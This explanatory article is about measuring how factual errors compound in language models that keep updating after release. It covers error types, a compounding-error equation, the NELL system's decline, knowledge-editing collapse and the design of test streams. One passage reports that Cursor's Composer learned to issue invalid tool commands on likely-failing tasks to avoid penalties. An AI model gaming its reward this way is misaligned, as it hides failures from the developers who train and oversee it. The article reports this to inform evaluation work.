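# Measuring error accumulation in long-running self-updating models

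## How a self-updating model works and how its facts go wrong

A self-updating model is an AI system whose weights or stored memory keep changing after its developer releases it. In a language model, which is a program that predicts text, the weights are the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. Most AI models in use do not update themselves. The developer trains the model, tests it and releases it, and the weights then stay fixed. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, points out that fixed weights are important because they guarantee that the public gets the same model that was tested.

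A frozen model has no information about events after its training data ends, and it will repeat a mistake however often a user corrects it. A model that keeps learning can avoid both problems, but it can also learn something false and retain it, or lose an answer it used to get right. A test on release day will not catch these later errors.

### The update loop

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. For example, imagine a company called Tessaly Instruments, which makes microscopes and has its head office in Leeds. After the words "Tessaly's head office is in", a model might give Leeds a probability of 0.60 and Dublin 0.05. The log-probability is the natural logarithm of the probability, which is −0.51 for Leeds and −3.00 for Dublin. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero mean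 likelier answers. Researchers prefer log-probabilities because the probability of a whole sentence is a product of many small numbers, whereas its log-probability is a sum. The belief margin is the log-probability of the true answer minus that of a specified false answer, here about 2.48. While the margin is positive, the model favours Leeds over Dublin.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small amount of text. The training program computes how improbable the model finds the text, works out which way to nudge each weight to make it more probable, and takes a small step in that direction:

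θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ; xₜ)

Here θₜ stands for the weights of version t, xₜ for the item it learns from, and L for the loss, which is the text's log-probability with the sign reversed. The gradient ∇L determines the direction in which each weight moves, and the learning rate η scales the step. The formula has no term for whether xₜ is true, so if xₜ places Tessaly in Dublin, the step raises the probability of Dublin just as it would have raised the probability of Leeds if xₜ had said Leeds.

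Each round of learning is called an update. In an update, version t of the model learns from the next item in the stream, the ordered sequence of material it learns from, and becomes version t+1. Evaluators occasionally save a version as a checkpoint so that they can question it later. Each update starts from the previous version, including any errors in it, so errors can build on one another over a long run.

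Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, built a loop of this sort, called SEAL. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a passage and writes a list of its implications. The program fine-tunes the model on that list, and the researchers then ask questions about the passage without showing it again. Before any fine-tuning, the model got 32.7% of these questions right. Fine-tuning on the passage alone raised the score only to 33.5%, while fine-tuning on the model's own implications raised it to 39.7%. The score reached 47.0% after two rounds of reinforcement learning, which rewarded the lists that had produced the best updates. Even then, the model missed more than half the questions. Failing to learn a new fact is common, and evaluators should distinguish it from losing an old one.

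### Where the learning is stored

A developer can let an update change every weight. This gives the model the most capacity to learn the new material, but the same update can also alter anything the model already gets right.

SEAL uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which takes fewer computing resources than training all the weights. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small added set. The weights of one layer form a large grid of numbers, W, and LoRA adds the product of two thin grids, B and A, to it. If W measures 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a width of 16, the two thin grids hold 131,072 in total, less than 1% as many. Updates can still damage old facts even though W is frozen, because the model computes with W + BA, and a change in BA can alter any answer the layer helps compute.

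Knowledge editing is narrower. It tries to find the weights that carry a single fact and change only those. For example, an edit might aim to make the model name a different city when asked where Tessaly's head office is, without changing anything else. An evaluator has to measure whether anything else changed.

The remaining option is to leave the weights unchanged and keep an external memory of notes or documents. When a question comes up, the software gives the model the relevant ones. An update means writing, revising or deleting a note. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative treats this separately from learning in the weights, chiefly because an operator can delete a bad document, whereas nobody yet knows how to reliably remove a bad pattern from the weights. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session wrote each memory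 and lets developers restore an earlier version. The nearest equivalent for weights is to go back to an old checkpoint, which also discards every true thing the model has learned since.

Whether an error is stored in a weight or in a note matters a lot for repair. It matters less for accuracy, since a user who asks about Tessaly and is told "Dublin" is equally misinformed in either case.

### Which systems update themselves in late 2026

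Widely used products that update themselves mostly do so by changing a stored memory rather than the model's weights. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that a frontier model's weights are frozen once it is deployed, and that what Claude, Anthropic's assistant, seems to remember about a user comes from a separate database. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, from October 2026, still describes deployed language models as largely static.

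Some AI systems now revise their own stored memories. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes a background process that reviews a user's past ChatGPT conversations and rewrites the stored memories without being asked. The newest version began rolling out on June 4, 2026, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works*. Anthropic had released a feature with the same name as a research preview a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes it as a scheduled process that reviews AI agents' past sessions, extracts patterns and reorganises their memory. Developers can inspect the changes first or let them take effect automatically.

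At least one product has a model whose weights change on a short cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, an undated company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, explains how Composer, the coding model made by the code editor company Cursor, learns from its users. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens of interaction with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into a reward signal, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it if no significant regression turns up. A new version could appear as often as every five hours. For Tab, its model for suggesting edits, Cursor reported that rolling out a checkpoint and gathering data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours.

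Composer learns coding habits rather than facts about head offices, but its history shows that live training can teach a model behavior that no one intended. The training pipeline originally discarded any example in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because those failures were then not penalized. The developers had to start counting the invalid commands as negative examples.

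*Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model whose parts update at different speeds. Before the model overwrites a fast-changing part, a "sleep" phase copies what that part has learned into a newly added low-rank set of weights in a slower part, while the older weights stay fixed. In a second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes synthetic text and trains on it.

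Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, describe a model that updates itself without training. The 27-billion-weight model inspects its own weights, writes code that changes some of them, and tests the effect on practice problems. Its best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 mathematics problems it had never seen. A 9-billion-weight model in the same family submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. Each session starts again from the original weights, so the edits do not accumulate, and the effect of many successive edits remains unknown. The edits also concern problem-solving rather than facts.

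### Five ways for one fact to go wrong

Go back to Tessaly Instruments, and assume that at release the model correctly answers "Leeds".

Suppose an article in the stream wrongly gives the head office as Dublin, and the model afterwards answers "Dublin". This is an absorbed error, meaning a false answer the model gives because it learned the same falsehood from the stream. If the model had given a different wrong answer, such as "Cardiff", the article would be a much less likely cause.

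Now suppose that the stream contains nothing false about Tessaly, but after several hundred updates on football, tax law and protein chemistry, the model starts answering "Birmingham". Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, though it is often less sudden than the name suggests. The same weights store many facts, so an update that makes new text more probable also changes weights that old answers depend on. Behrouz and colleagues trace the problem to limited capacity, since a model with a fixed number of weights has to overwrite some of what they hold. When Zweiger and colleagues ran SEAL on one passage after another and kept retesting the earlier ones, scores on those declined gradually, without complete collapse.

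How much a model forgets when it is updated depends heavily on how it is trained. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, taught a small model a new classification task and measured retention, the share of initially correct answers on other tasks that stayed correct. Retention was 97.02% at a very low learning rate but 32.88% at a rate one hundred times higher, and at the higher rate the model also got worse at the new task.

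In a third case, the stream correctly reports that Tessaly has moved its research laboratory to Lyon. The model learns this but then also gives Lyon as the head office. This is a collateral error, in which updating one fact makes a related fact wrong. It is easy to miss because the model would answer a question about the laboratory correctly, so the update would count as a success.

The model can also supply the falsehood itself. Suppose it writes a summary of the British microscope industry and mistakenly puts Tessaly in Sheffield. If that summary becomes material for a later update, the mistake becomes a recycled error. SEAL trains the model on implications it wrote, whether they are true or false. The SEAL researchers tested the result with questions about each passage, so they would have missed any error the questions didn't cover. The sleep system deliberately mixes unrelated knowledge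 by bringing in a randomly chosen part of the network while the model writes its dreams. It then favours dreams that improve performance on a task, which filters out falsehoods only as far as the task exposes them. Memory systems also feed a model's writing back to it. *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a memory as compressed information that a model writes for a future instance of itself.

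Finally, Tessaly may really move, to Manchester, in March. A model that still answers "Leeds" in April is out of date, even though the model itself hasn't changed. In OpenAI's example from ChatGPT's memory, a user comes home from a trip to Singapore, asks for a takeaway that is still open, and gets a list of restaurants in Singapore. The new system is supposed to revise "going to Singapore in July" to "went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that OpenAI's internal score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

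These causes can combine. A model may learn "Dublin" from an article in March, repeat it in a summary in April, and learn it again from that summary in May. To trace this history, an evaluator needs more than the final answer: a record of the stream, and copies of the model that learned from a different stream.

### How a level score hides the losses

A model that keeps learning gains some correct answers while it loses others. Asking it the same questions at every checkpoint and plotting the percentage correct can hide the losses, because the gains cancel them.

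Cho and colleagues observed this when they fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on 256 medical exam questions and compared its answers before and after on four unrelated tasks of 512 items each. On average, 3.56% of the items went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right. Across all 2,048 items, the model lost about 73 correct answers and gained about 74, so overall accuracy rose by only 0.05 points.

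The tasks tested reasoning and common sense more than isolated facts, and this was one short round of training. In some of the flips, the model may also have barely preferred its original answer. Log-probabilities measure how strong that preference is, so they can reveal changes that the score misses. If the probability of "Leeds" falls from 0.60 to 0.40 while that of "Dublin" rises from 0.05 to 0.30, the model still answers "Leeds" and the score stays the same. But the belief margin has shrunk from 2.48 to 0.29, and another shift in the same direction could change the answer.

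An evaluator wants to know how much accuracy a model loses over a long run, by which route, and at what rate. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly at release. After 50 updates it again answers 700 correctly, but 60 of the original 700 are now wrong and 60 others are now right. Accuracy is 70% both times, while retention is 640 out of 700, or 91.4%. Suppose the 60 losses consist of 22 absorbed errors, 20 cases of forgetting, 9 collateral errors, 5 recycled errors, and 4 answers that have become outdated. If 15 of these losses occurred in the first 25 updates and 45 in the next 25, the rate of loss tripled from 0.6 to 1.8 answers per update, even though accuracy was the same at the start and the end.

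The breakdown matters because a remedy for one kind of error can worsen another. Updating less often, for instance, should slow forgetting but will leave more answers out of date.

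## Why short tests miss slow compounding

In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the model lost 15 answers in the first 25 updates and 45 in the next 25. An evaluator who stopped at update 25 and assumed a steady rate would have forecast 30 losses by update 50, half the true number. The rate can climb like this when errors produce further errors, as recycled errors can. Few errors exist early in a run to start this process, so it is hardest to see during the period a short test covers.

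Current tests are often short. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) follows a model through twenty writes. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) updates an 8-billion-weight model from a chain of four monthly copies of Wikipedia and checks it on facts that stayed the same throughout. Tests of this length can catch quick damage. In the twenty-write study, average accuracy on a set of general benchmarks fell from 81.0% to 62.3%. But they can miss damage that builds up slowly over many more updates. At Composer's fastest pace, a new version every five hours, twenty updates take about four days and 500 take about fifteen weeks.

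### A model of errors that breed errors

A probe is a question with a known answer that the evaluator asks at every checkpoint and keeps out of the stream. Take only the probes that the model answered correctly at the start, and let e be the share of them that it now gets wrong. A simple equation for how e changes is

de/dt = (a + b·e)(1 − e)

where t counts updates. The rate a covers fresh errors, which arrive whether or not the model has made any before. The rate b covers errors that grow out of existing ones, so the equation multiplies it by e. The factor (1 − e) is there because the model can only lose answers it still has. Marketing researchers use the same equation, the Bass model, for the spread of a new product, which some people buy unprompted and others buy because they have seen it.

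Suppose a is 0.0002 and b is 0.01 per update, and the model already answers 100 of 1,000 probes incorrectly. In the next update, it loses about 0.18 correct answers to fresh errors (0.0002 × 900) and 0.90 to the influence of earlier errors (0.01 × 0.1 × 900).

To find e at any time, put everything that contains e on one side:

de / [(a + b·e)(1 − e)] = dt

The left side splits into two simpler fractions, [b/(a + b·e) + 1/(1 − e)] de / (a + b). Integrating from e = 0 at t = 0 gives

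ln[(a + b·e) / (a(1 − e))] = (a + b)t

and solving for e gives

e(t) = a(E − 1) / (b + aE), where E = exp((a + b)t)

After 300 updates, for example, E is exp(3.06), or 21.33, and e is 0.00407 / 0.01427, or 28.5%. Without compounding, b is zero and the formula for e simplifies to 1 − exp(−at).

| Updates | Wrong share, b = 0.01 | Wrong share, b = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.44% | 0.40% |
| 100 | 3.4% | 2.0% |
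| 300 | 28.5% | 5.8% |
| 500 | 76.2% | 9.5% |

These rates are illustrative and do not come from any real model. With 1,000 probes, the evaluator would expect 4.4 wrong answers at update 20 if errors compound and 4.0 if they don't, a difference too small to detect. Extending a straight line through the first 20 updates gives a forecast loss of 11% by update 500.

Early data give little information about the compounding rate b because, for small t, e is approximately at + a(b − a)t²/2, and b appears only in the second term. That term raises the total by a fraction of about bt/2, which is 10% at update 20. Errors that grow out of earlier ones overtake fresh ones only when b·e exceeds a, which happens here when e passes 2%, at about update 70. A shorter test therefore mostly measures a. The loss is fastest around update 384, at 0.26 percentage points per update, thirteen times the initial rate.

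The equation leaves out correction, which can lower e when a later article corrects a wrong answer. Subtracting a term c·e from the right-hand side allows for this, and with c = 0.02 the wrong share levels off at about 1.9% instead of climbing. Some evidence suggests that repetition helps in this way. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* (2026) fed long texts to 14 models in small chunks and tracked their answers to a fixed set of questions. Average accuracy fell at later intervals but held up better on novels, probably because novels repeat the same information.

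The equation also allows error to rise all the way to 100%, although a model that constantly reads about France is unlikely ever to lose the name of its capital. It assumes that a and b are constant and the same for every fact. It produces only smooth curves, whereas a belief can flip abruptly and some editing methods wreck a model within a few dozen updates. The equation is useful for showing what a short test could miss, rather than for predicting what a given model will do.

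### The Never-Ending Language Learner

An early self-updating system lost accuracy as it ran for months. Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues (2010) describe this system, the Never-Ending Language Learner (NELL), in *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning*. They built it at Carnegie Mellon University. NELL read web pages, stored facts such as "Troy is in Michigan" in a database, retrained its reading components on those facts, and then read again. It was not a language model in today's sense. The researchers gave it 123 categories and 55 relations, with 10 to 15 examples of each. In 67 days it completed 66 rounds and stored 242,453 beliefs.

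The researchers then took a random sample of 100 beliefs from each third of the run and judged whether they were correct.

| Rounds | Beliefs added | Estimated share correct | Implied false beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | about 8,900 |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | about 22,600 |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | about 32,700 |

In each successive period, NELL added fewer beliefs but more false ones. The accuracy of new beliefs fell from 90% to 57%, a drop far larger than the margin of error, which is roughly 6 to 10 points for each percentage with samples of 100. Anyone who had stopped after round 22 would have reported 90%. Even the accuracy of the whole database, 74%, is much higher than that of the beliefs NELL was adding by the end, because it includes the good early beliefs.

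Carlson and colleagues traced how NELL came to classify "persistent cookies", which are browser files, as a baked good. NELL had already correctly classified cookies as a baked good. One component found "cookies" before the words "are enabled in" on web pages, and learned to treat whatever comes before those words as a baked good. It therefore proposed "persistent cookies". A second component, which classified phrases by their form, gave a high probability to anything ending in "cookies", so NELL accepted the proposal. The design relied on components making different mistakes, but here two made the same one. This version of NELL also never removed accepted beliefs.

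Compounding explains only part of the decline. NELL learned the easiest facts first, so new beliefs would have become less reliable even if no error had led to another. The researchers name both causes but do not measure how much each contributed. To find out, they could have run a second copy of NELL that retrained only on beliefs a person had verified. The damage also varied by category. In a closer check of 14 categories and relations, record labels stayed at 100% correct, while card games fell from 40% to 20% to zero as NELL absorbed spam from casino websites.

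People did little to correct NELL during this run. The plan allowed for 10 to 15 minutes of human help a day, but someone instead spent a few minutes after every ten rounds reviewing the inference rules NELL proposed. They approved 92% of the rules, and nobody removed false beliefs. Later versions could delete beliefs, and people flagged about 85,000 errors over the first 802 rounds. NELL's reading accuracy rose in those years, but the developers were also changing the software, so we can't credit all of the improvement to human correction.

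### From dozens of edits to thousands

The effect of run length is easier to see in knowledge editing, because the researcher decides exactly how many changes the model receives. In *Should We Really Edit Language Models?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) edited several models one fact at a time and tested their general abilities along the way. The table shows the percentage scores of one model, Llama2-7B, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, after edits by four methods.

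| Edits | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.7 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 |
| 500 | not given | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 |
| 1,000 | not given | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 |

Guessing at random on a four-option exam would score about 25%, so a score near zero means that the model had stopped giving usable answers. All four methods would have passed a test of ten edits. ROME would have failed a test of 50, but MEMIT would have passed it and still scored zero by 500. A number of edits that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. PMET was harmless to Llama2-7B after 1,000 edits, but Mistral-7B's score fell from 62.0% after ten PMET edits to zero after twenty. When Li and colleagues continued to 10,000 edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET, the models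 answered every input with an empty string or random characters.

Researchers in image recognition had already met this problem in models that keep adapting to unlabelled images after release, for example as fog turns to rain. *RDumb* (2023) showed that many methods for adapting this way collapse over a long run, including some designed for continual use, and that an earlier benchmark was too short and too uneven in difficulty to reveal the collapse. *RDumb++* (2026) uses streams of one million images and reports that methods that look stable for 10,000 steps often fail by the end. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) also treats the field's standard benchmarks as unsuitable for judging long-term stability.

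The editing results from 2024 are out of date in one important respect, because newer editors survive far longer runs. In *More Edits, More Stable*, presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) study lifelong normalization. For each edit, the editor computes a gradient, a list of numbers for how the output of a layer should change. It keeps a running mean m and standard deviation σ of these numbers over all edits so far, and replaces each number z with (z − m)/σ before it changes any weights. This removes the shift common to all the edits and keeps the size of each change within bounds. The researchers prove that, under certain assumptions, updates for unrelated facts then interfere less and less with one another.

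The paper's own editor, StableEdit, made 20,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and scored 90.6% on giving the new answers, while MEMIT scored 0.14% on the same task. On a different dataset, StableEdit's score fell from 81.2% after 17,000 edits to 72.4% after 500,000, but did not collapse. The model's scores on five language-understanding tasks also stayed close to their original level through 30,000 edits.

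Ma and colleagues even found that early edits helped later ones. The second half of a 20,000-edit sequence went better when the model had already been through the first half, because the editor had more data for its running mean and standard deviation. This result is about learning new facts rather than keeping old ones, but it shows that updates don't necessarily become more harmful as they accumulate.

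StableEdit makes 100 edits per update, while Li and colleagues made one, so StableEdit's 20,000 edits are only 200 updates and its 500,000 are 5,000. Removing the normalization did not always wreck the model. In one comparison on Mistral-7B, the edits failed to register, and the score for giving the new answers dropped from 78.90% to 39.13%, almost exactly the unedited model's 39.14%.

None of this shows whether the edits are true. The main scores for model editing are efficacy (whether the model gives the new answer), generalization (whether it still does when the question is reworded) and specificity (whether unrelated answers stay the same). Suppose someone edits a model to place Tessaly's head office in Dublin. If the model answers "Dublin" to every version of the question and its answers about other companies don't change, the edit gets full marks on all three, whether or not the office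 is there. An editor could be just as stable over half a million edits if all of them were false.

### When a short run supports a forecast

Long runs are expensive, so it is tempting to extrapolate from short ones. *In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a good case for judging this practice because it makes a forecast from four updates and then reports longer sequences.

Liu and colleagues' method teaches new facts to compressed models, which store each weight as one of 16 codes. Many slightly different values round to the same code, and the method moves weights only within these rounding intervals, so rounding them again gives back the released file. A weight's "room" is its distance from the nearer edge of its interval. The team taught a 1.7-billion-weight model four sets of 500 facts, one set per update.

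| After update | Recall of first set | Recall of newest set | Average room left (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.9% | 50.9% | 3.01 |
| 2 | 33.5% | 42.7% | 2.49 |
| 3 | 19.9% | 35.8% | 2.05 |
| 4 | 15.7% | 29.7% | 1.69 |

The room shrank by nearly the same factor each time (0.827, 0.825 and 0.824). Something like this could be expected, because the method scales each weight's movement to the room it has left. Recall of the newest set fell by similar factors. If both trends continue, the total the model can ever learn is the sum of a geometric series, 50.9% / (1 − 0.8254), or about 292% of one set (roughly 1,460 facts). The model would use up 90% of this capacity within twelve updates.

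The forecast from the four-update run was a little optimistic but useful. In a separate run of six sets, the room again shrank by a factor of 0.81 to 0.85 per update. Recall of the newest set started at 54.8%. The factor from the four-update run predicts 21.0% for the sixth set, and the measured figure was 18.2%.

Its underlying assumption, that the amount learned per unit of room stays constant, held up less well. Over four updates, that amount was almost constant. Over six, it fell by 18% on a file the researchers had compressed themselves and rose by 33% on a published compressed version of the same model. In a variant where the room never shrinks, recall of the newest set still fell by half, from 54.6% to 27.1%. Lack of room explained only about a quarter of the decline. The researchers attribute most of the rest to weights that had almost reached the limit of their movement. The share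 of these weights grew from 0.28% to 2.38% over six updates, and the growth sped up at the end. The regularity seen over four updates was real, but lack of room was not the main reason the model was learning less.

The loss of old facts followed no regular pattern that could be extrapolated. Recall of the first set fell by factors of 0.66, 0.59 and 0.79. The loss also depended heavily on the training recipe. In six-set runs, the model kept 19.3% of what it had first learned from the first set, but 84.8% when the researchers mixed earlier material into each update. In both of these runs, one failure first appeared at the sixth update, when a single weight out of about 1.4 billion left its interval.

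A short run supports a forecast when there is an independent reason to expect the shape of the curve, the factor stays steady over several updates, and at least one longer run has confirmed it. The coming updates must also resemble those in the test. All the sets in these experiments came from one generator and shared the same templates and vocabulary, but the news that a deployed model receives will be less uniform.

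### Choosing how long to run a test

If at all possible, the evaluator should run the test for N updates, where N is the number of updates the model will receive before its operator retires it or rebuilds it from a clean version. A batch of 100 edits counts as one update if the product applies them together. A model that updates every five hours and is rebuilt every 90 days has an N of 432. The test need not take 90 days, because the evaluator can feed in the stream as fast as the hardware allows.

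If running all N updates is impractical, the evaluator can decide how large a loss would be unacceptable by update N and calculate the smallest b that would cause it. The test should then run for at least 1/b updates. Suppose N is 500, the limit is 20%, and a pilot run suggests that a is about 0.0002. The equation gives a 20% loss at update 500 when b is about 0.003, so the test should last at least 333 updates. A test of only 100 updates would be of little use, because the evaluator would expect 23 wrong answers per 1,000 probes with compounding and 20 without.

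The total number of new errors can look acceptable while their rate is rising, so it helps to split the run into equal parts and compare the new errors in each. In this example, with 1,000 probes that the model got right at the start, the three thirds of a 333-update test would have about 26, 35 and 46 new errors if b is 0.003, and about 22, 21 and 21 if b is zero. Random variation could obscure a difference of that size, so the number of probes matters as well as the number of updates.

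If the losses are rising, the operator should lengthen the test or rebuild the model sooner. If they are level, the operator can reasonably forecast from 333 updates to 500, as long as the training recipe and the kind of material stay the same. The forecast would not predict a sudden collapse like MEMIT's between 100 and 500 edits, so where a collapse would do serious harm, the operator should rebuild the model no later than the last update the test covered.

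## Building the stream of updates

The material used for a test's N updates limits which errors can appear. Suppose one article wrongly places Tessaly's head office in Dublin and nothing later in the stream mentions the company. The false belief then has little chance to lead to others, so the measured compounding rate b will be close to zero even if the model is very prone to compounding errors.

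### Where the claims come from

The evaluator can take claims from real changes in the world, invent them, or replay what users told an earlier version of the model.

Real changes are the closest match to the news a deployed model reads. *Can Structural Cues Save LLMs?* (2026) points out that real streams carry many events at once, which develop at different speeds and arrive mixed with unrelated material. Real changes are hard to label, because someone has to establish what changed, when it changed and whether the report is right. They also become less useful as tests over time, because newer models have already seen the facts in training. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dataset of political changes from 2021 to 2023, in which one entry updates the UK's leader from Boris Johnson to Rishi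 Sunak. An evaluator can detect which facts a model already knows by asking every question once before the first update.

Invented facts avoid that problem, but it matters how the evaluator invents them. Some datasets alter a well-known fact, for instance by moving the UK from Europe to Oceania, which clashes with other things the model has learned about the UK. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on altered versions of widely documented facts, it answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. Their dataset, ParallelEvents, describes fictional typhoons, elections and tournaments between 2030 and 2035. It has 24,530 entities, and people edited about 35% of them to keep the invented world consistent, so that no two disasters share a place and time.

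A model may still learn about a fictional typhoon differently from how it learns that a familiar company has moved. It has no older answer about the typhoon to replace, so results on invented facts may understate how hard it is to correct an existing belief. Models can also refuse to answer. When Zheng and colleagues supplied the relevant invented facts to Llama-3.1-8B through retrieval, it declined 72.53% of the time. The evaluator should count refusals separately from false beliefs.

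Replayed user logs match deployment best, including its typing errors and jokes. They also contain personal information, which a test run can copy into every checkpoint. If a user later withdraws consent, the evaluator can't reliably remove what the weights have learned. Labelling is harder than for news, since often only the user can confirm a claim such as "we moved offices last week". *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) describes labelling medical calls in bulk with automated raters trained on clinicians' labels. Those raters score qualities such as tone, coherence and adherence to policy, which is easier than checking whether a caller's statements are true. A simulated log avoids the privacy problem but is somewhat less realistic. *MetaClaw* (2026) uses one with 934 questions over 44 simulated workdays.

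### WikiBigEdit

WikiBigEdit is probably the largest stream of this kind built from real changes. It is made from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Norway, capital, Oslo). *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2025) introduced it.

Their software downloads successive snapshots of Wikidata and compares each with the one before to separate unchanged triples from new or changed ones. It then discards circular triples, names in non-Roman characters, single characters, phrases of more than about five words, and subject-relation pairs with several possible objects. GPT-3.5 turns each remaining triple into a question and answer, and a last filter checks that the question names the subject and relation without revealing the answer.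 Snapshots from February to July 2024 yielded 506,035 questions in eight batches, which the models receive in date order.

| Batch | Period in 2024 | Questions | Questions per day (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–20 February | 26,790 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 20 February–1 March | 32,901 | 3,300 |
| 3 | 1–20 March | 54,802 | 2,900 |
| 4 | 20 March–1 April | 43,554 | 3,600 |
| 5 | 1 April–1 May | 121,754 | 4,100 |
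| 6 | 1 May–1 June | 101,550 | 3,300 |
| 7 | 1–20 June | 69,251 | 3,600 |
| 8 | 20 June–1 July | 55,433 | 5,000 |

The batches are uneven because the dates of the available snapshots determine their size. The fifth is 4.5 times as large as the first, so if accuracy drops after the fifth, the cause could just as easily be its size as the number of earlier updates.

After each batch, the researchers test the model with five kinds of questions. The first three are the update questions, reworded versions of them, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. Locality questions are about similar facts that should not have changed. Two-step questions require the model to combine two updates. For example, it should use (podcast, named after, iPod) and (iPod, manufacturer, Apple) to work out which company makes the product that podcasts are named after.

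The researchers compared several ways of updating five models with 7 or 8 billion weights. For retrieval, they stored every question and answer in a memory and showed the model the two stored pairs most similar to the question at hand. For continual fine-tuning, they trained a LoRA of width 4 on one batch after another. In a variant with merging, they moved the weights only a quarter of the way towards the newly trained version after each batch. These are the average percentage scores for Llama-2-7B:

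| Method | Update | Reworded | Character voice | Two-step | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 49.9 | 47.7 | 41.2 | 43.9 | 48.6 |
| Retrieval | 96.2 | 84.9 | 72.6 | 51.1 | 56.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 63.1 | 56.5 | 47.2 | 43.7 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning with merging | 67.4 | 62.0 | 56.6 | 50.3 | 58.4 |

Retrieval's score of 96.2% is unsurprising because the memory contains the exact test questions. Retrieval roughly doubled the computing time per answer, and it found both facts needed for a two-step question only 10% of the time. As the memory filled, accuracy on reworded questions from older batches declined, even though the memory still contained every stored answer.

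Plain fine-tuning worked well for about the first 100,000 questions, then deteriorated until it was no better than not updating, and sometimes worse. With Mistral-7B, it averaged 29.2% on the update questions, compared with 48.8% before any update. Merging learned less at first but overtook plain fine-tuning after about 100,000 questions, and training on later batches sometimes improved answers about earlier ones.

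The specialised editing methods did worst. On Llama-2-7B, ROME and MEMIT collapsed within a few hundred edits. WISE, which stores its changed weights separately from the originals, avoided collapse but had fallen back to the unedited model's accuracy by 10,000 edits. Ma and colleagues ran a newer editor, UltraEdit, on the same data with Qwen2.5-7B, and its scores dropped sharply between 400,000 and 500,000 edits.

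WikiBigEdit's labels have a weakness for measuring error accumulation because a change in Wikidata is not necessarily a change in the world. One question asks for the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, who was born in 1048, so the "update" can only be an old fact that somebody recently entered. Only 10,409 of the questions, about 2%, carry a date, and many of those dates fall well before the batch. An evaluator needs to know whether the world changed or only the entry did. If Tessaly moves away from Leeds in March, "Leeds" was correct until then, but if a volunteer corrects a mistaken entry, the old answer was never right. The filters also check an entry's form but not its truth, so errors in Wikidata enter the stream.

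The models could also answer a substantial part of the stream before any update. Thede and colleagues count 82% of the questions as unsolved at that point, yet their five models scored between 41% and 50% on average. The two figures evidently count answers differently, but both show some prior knowledge.

### Order, rate, repetition and wording

Claims about real changes should arrive in date order. Otherwise the model may read that Tessaly has moved to Manchester before it reads an older article placing the company in Leeds, and could reasonably end up with the wrong answer. FutureSim, a forecasting benchmark listed in *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), reveals the news chronologically.

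Undated claims can go in any order. One order may happen to suit one model, so the evaluator should try several and give every model the same ones. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) compares two memory designs for a coding agent on the same 27 random orderings of the tasks, so neither design can score higher because it was given luckier orderings. The design that keeps a separate memory for each type of task beat a single shared memory by an average of 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1.

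The rate has two parts, the number of claims in each update and the number of updates. WikiBigEdit contains half a million facts, but fine-tuning on one batch at a time produces only eight updates, too few to show how errors build up over hundreds of versions. The evaluator should use the same number of claims per update as the product.

News reports repeat the same claims, so most claims in the stream should appear more than once. Some facts should also change more than once. *Can Large Language Models Keep Up?* notes that existing benchmarks tend to add different facts instead of updating the same one repeatedly. If Tessaly moves from Leeds to Manchester in March and then to York in September, the model can fail by still answering Manchester or by going back to Leeds. A stream with a single move would not reveal the second failure.

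Repeated claims should be worded differently each time, because varied wording affects how long a model retains them and makes it harder for the model to pass by memorizing a sentence. The test should also use the format the product learns from, such as articles. WikiBigEdit trains models on bare questions and answers, whereas Zheng and colleagues use a language model to write news articles of around 1,000 words that contain the new facts.

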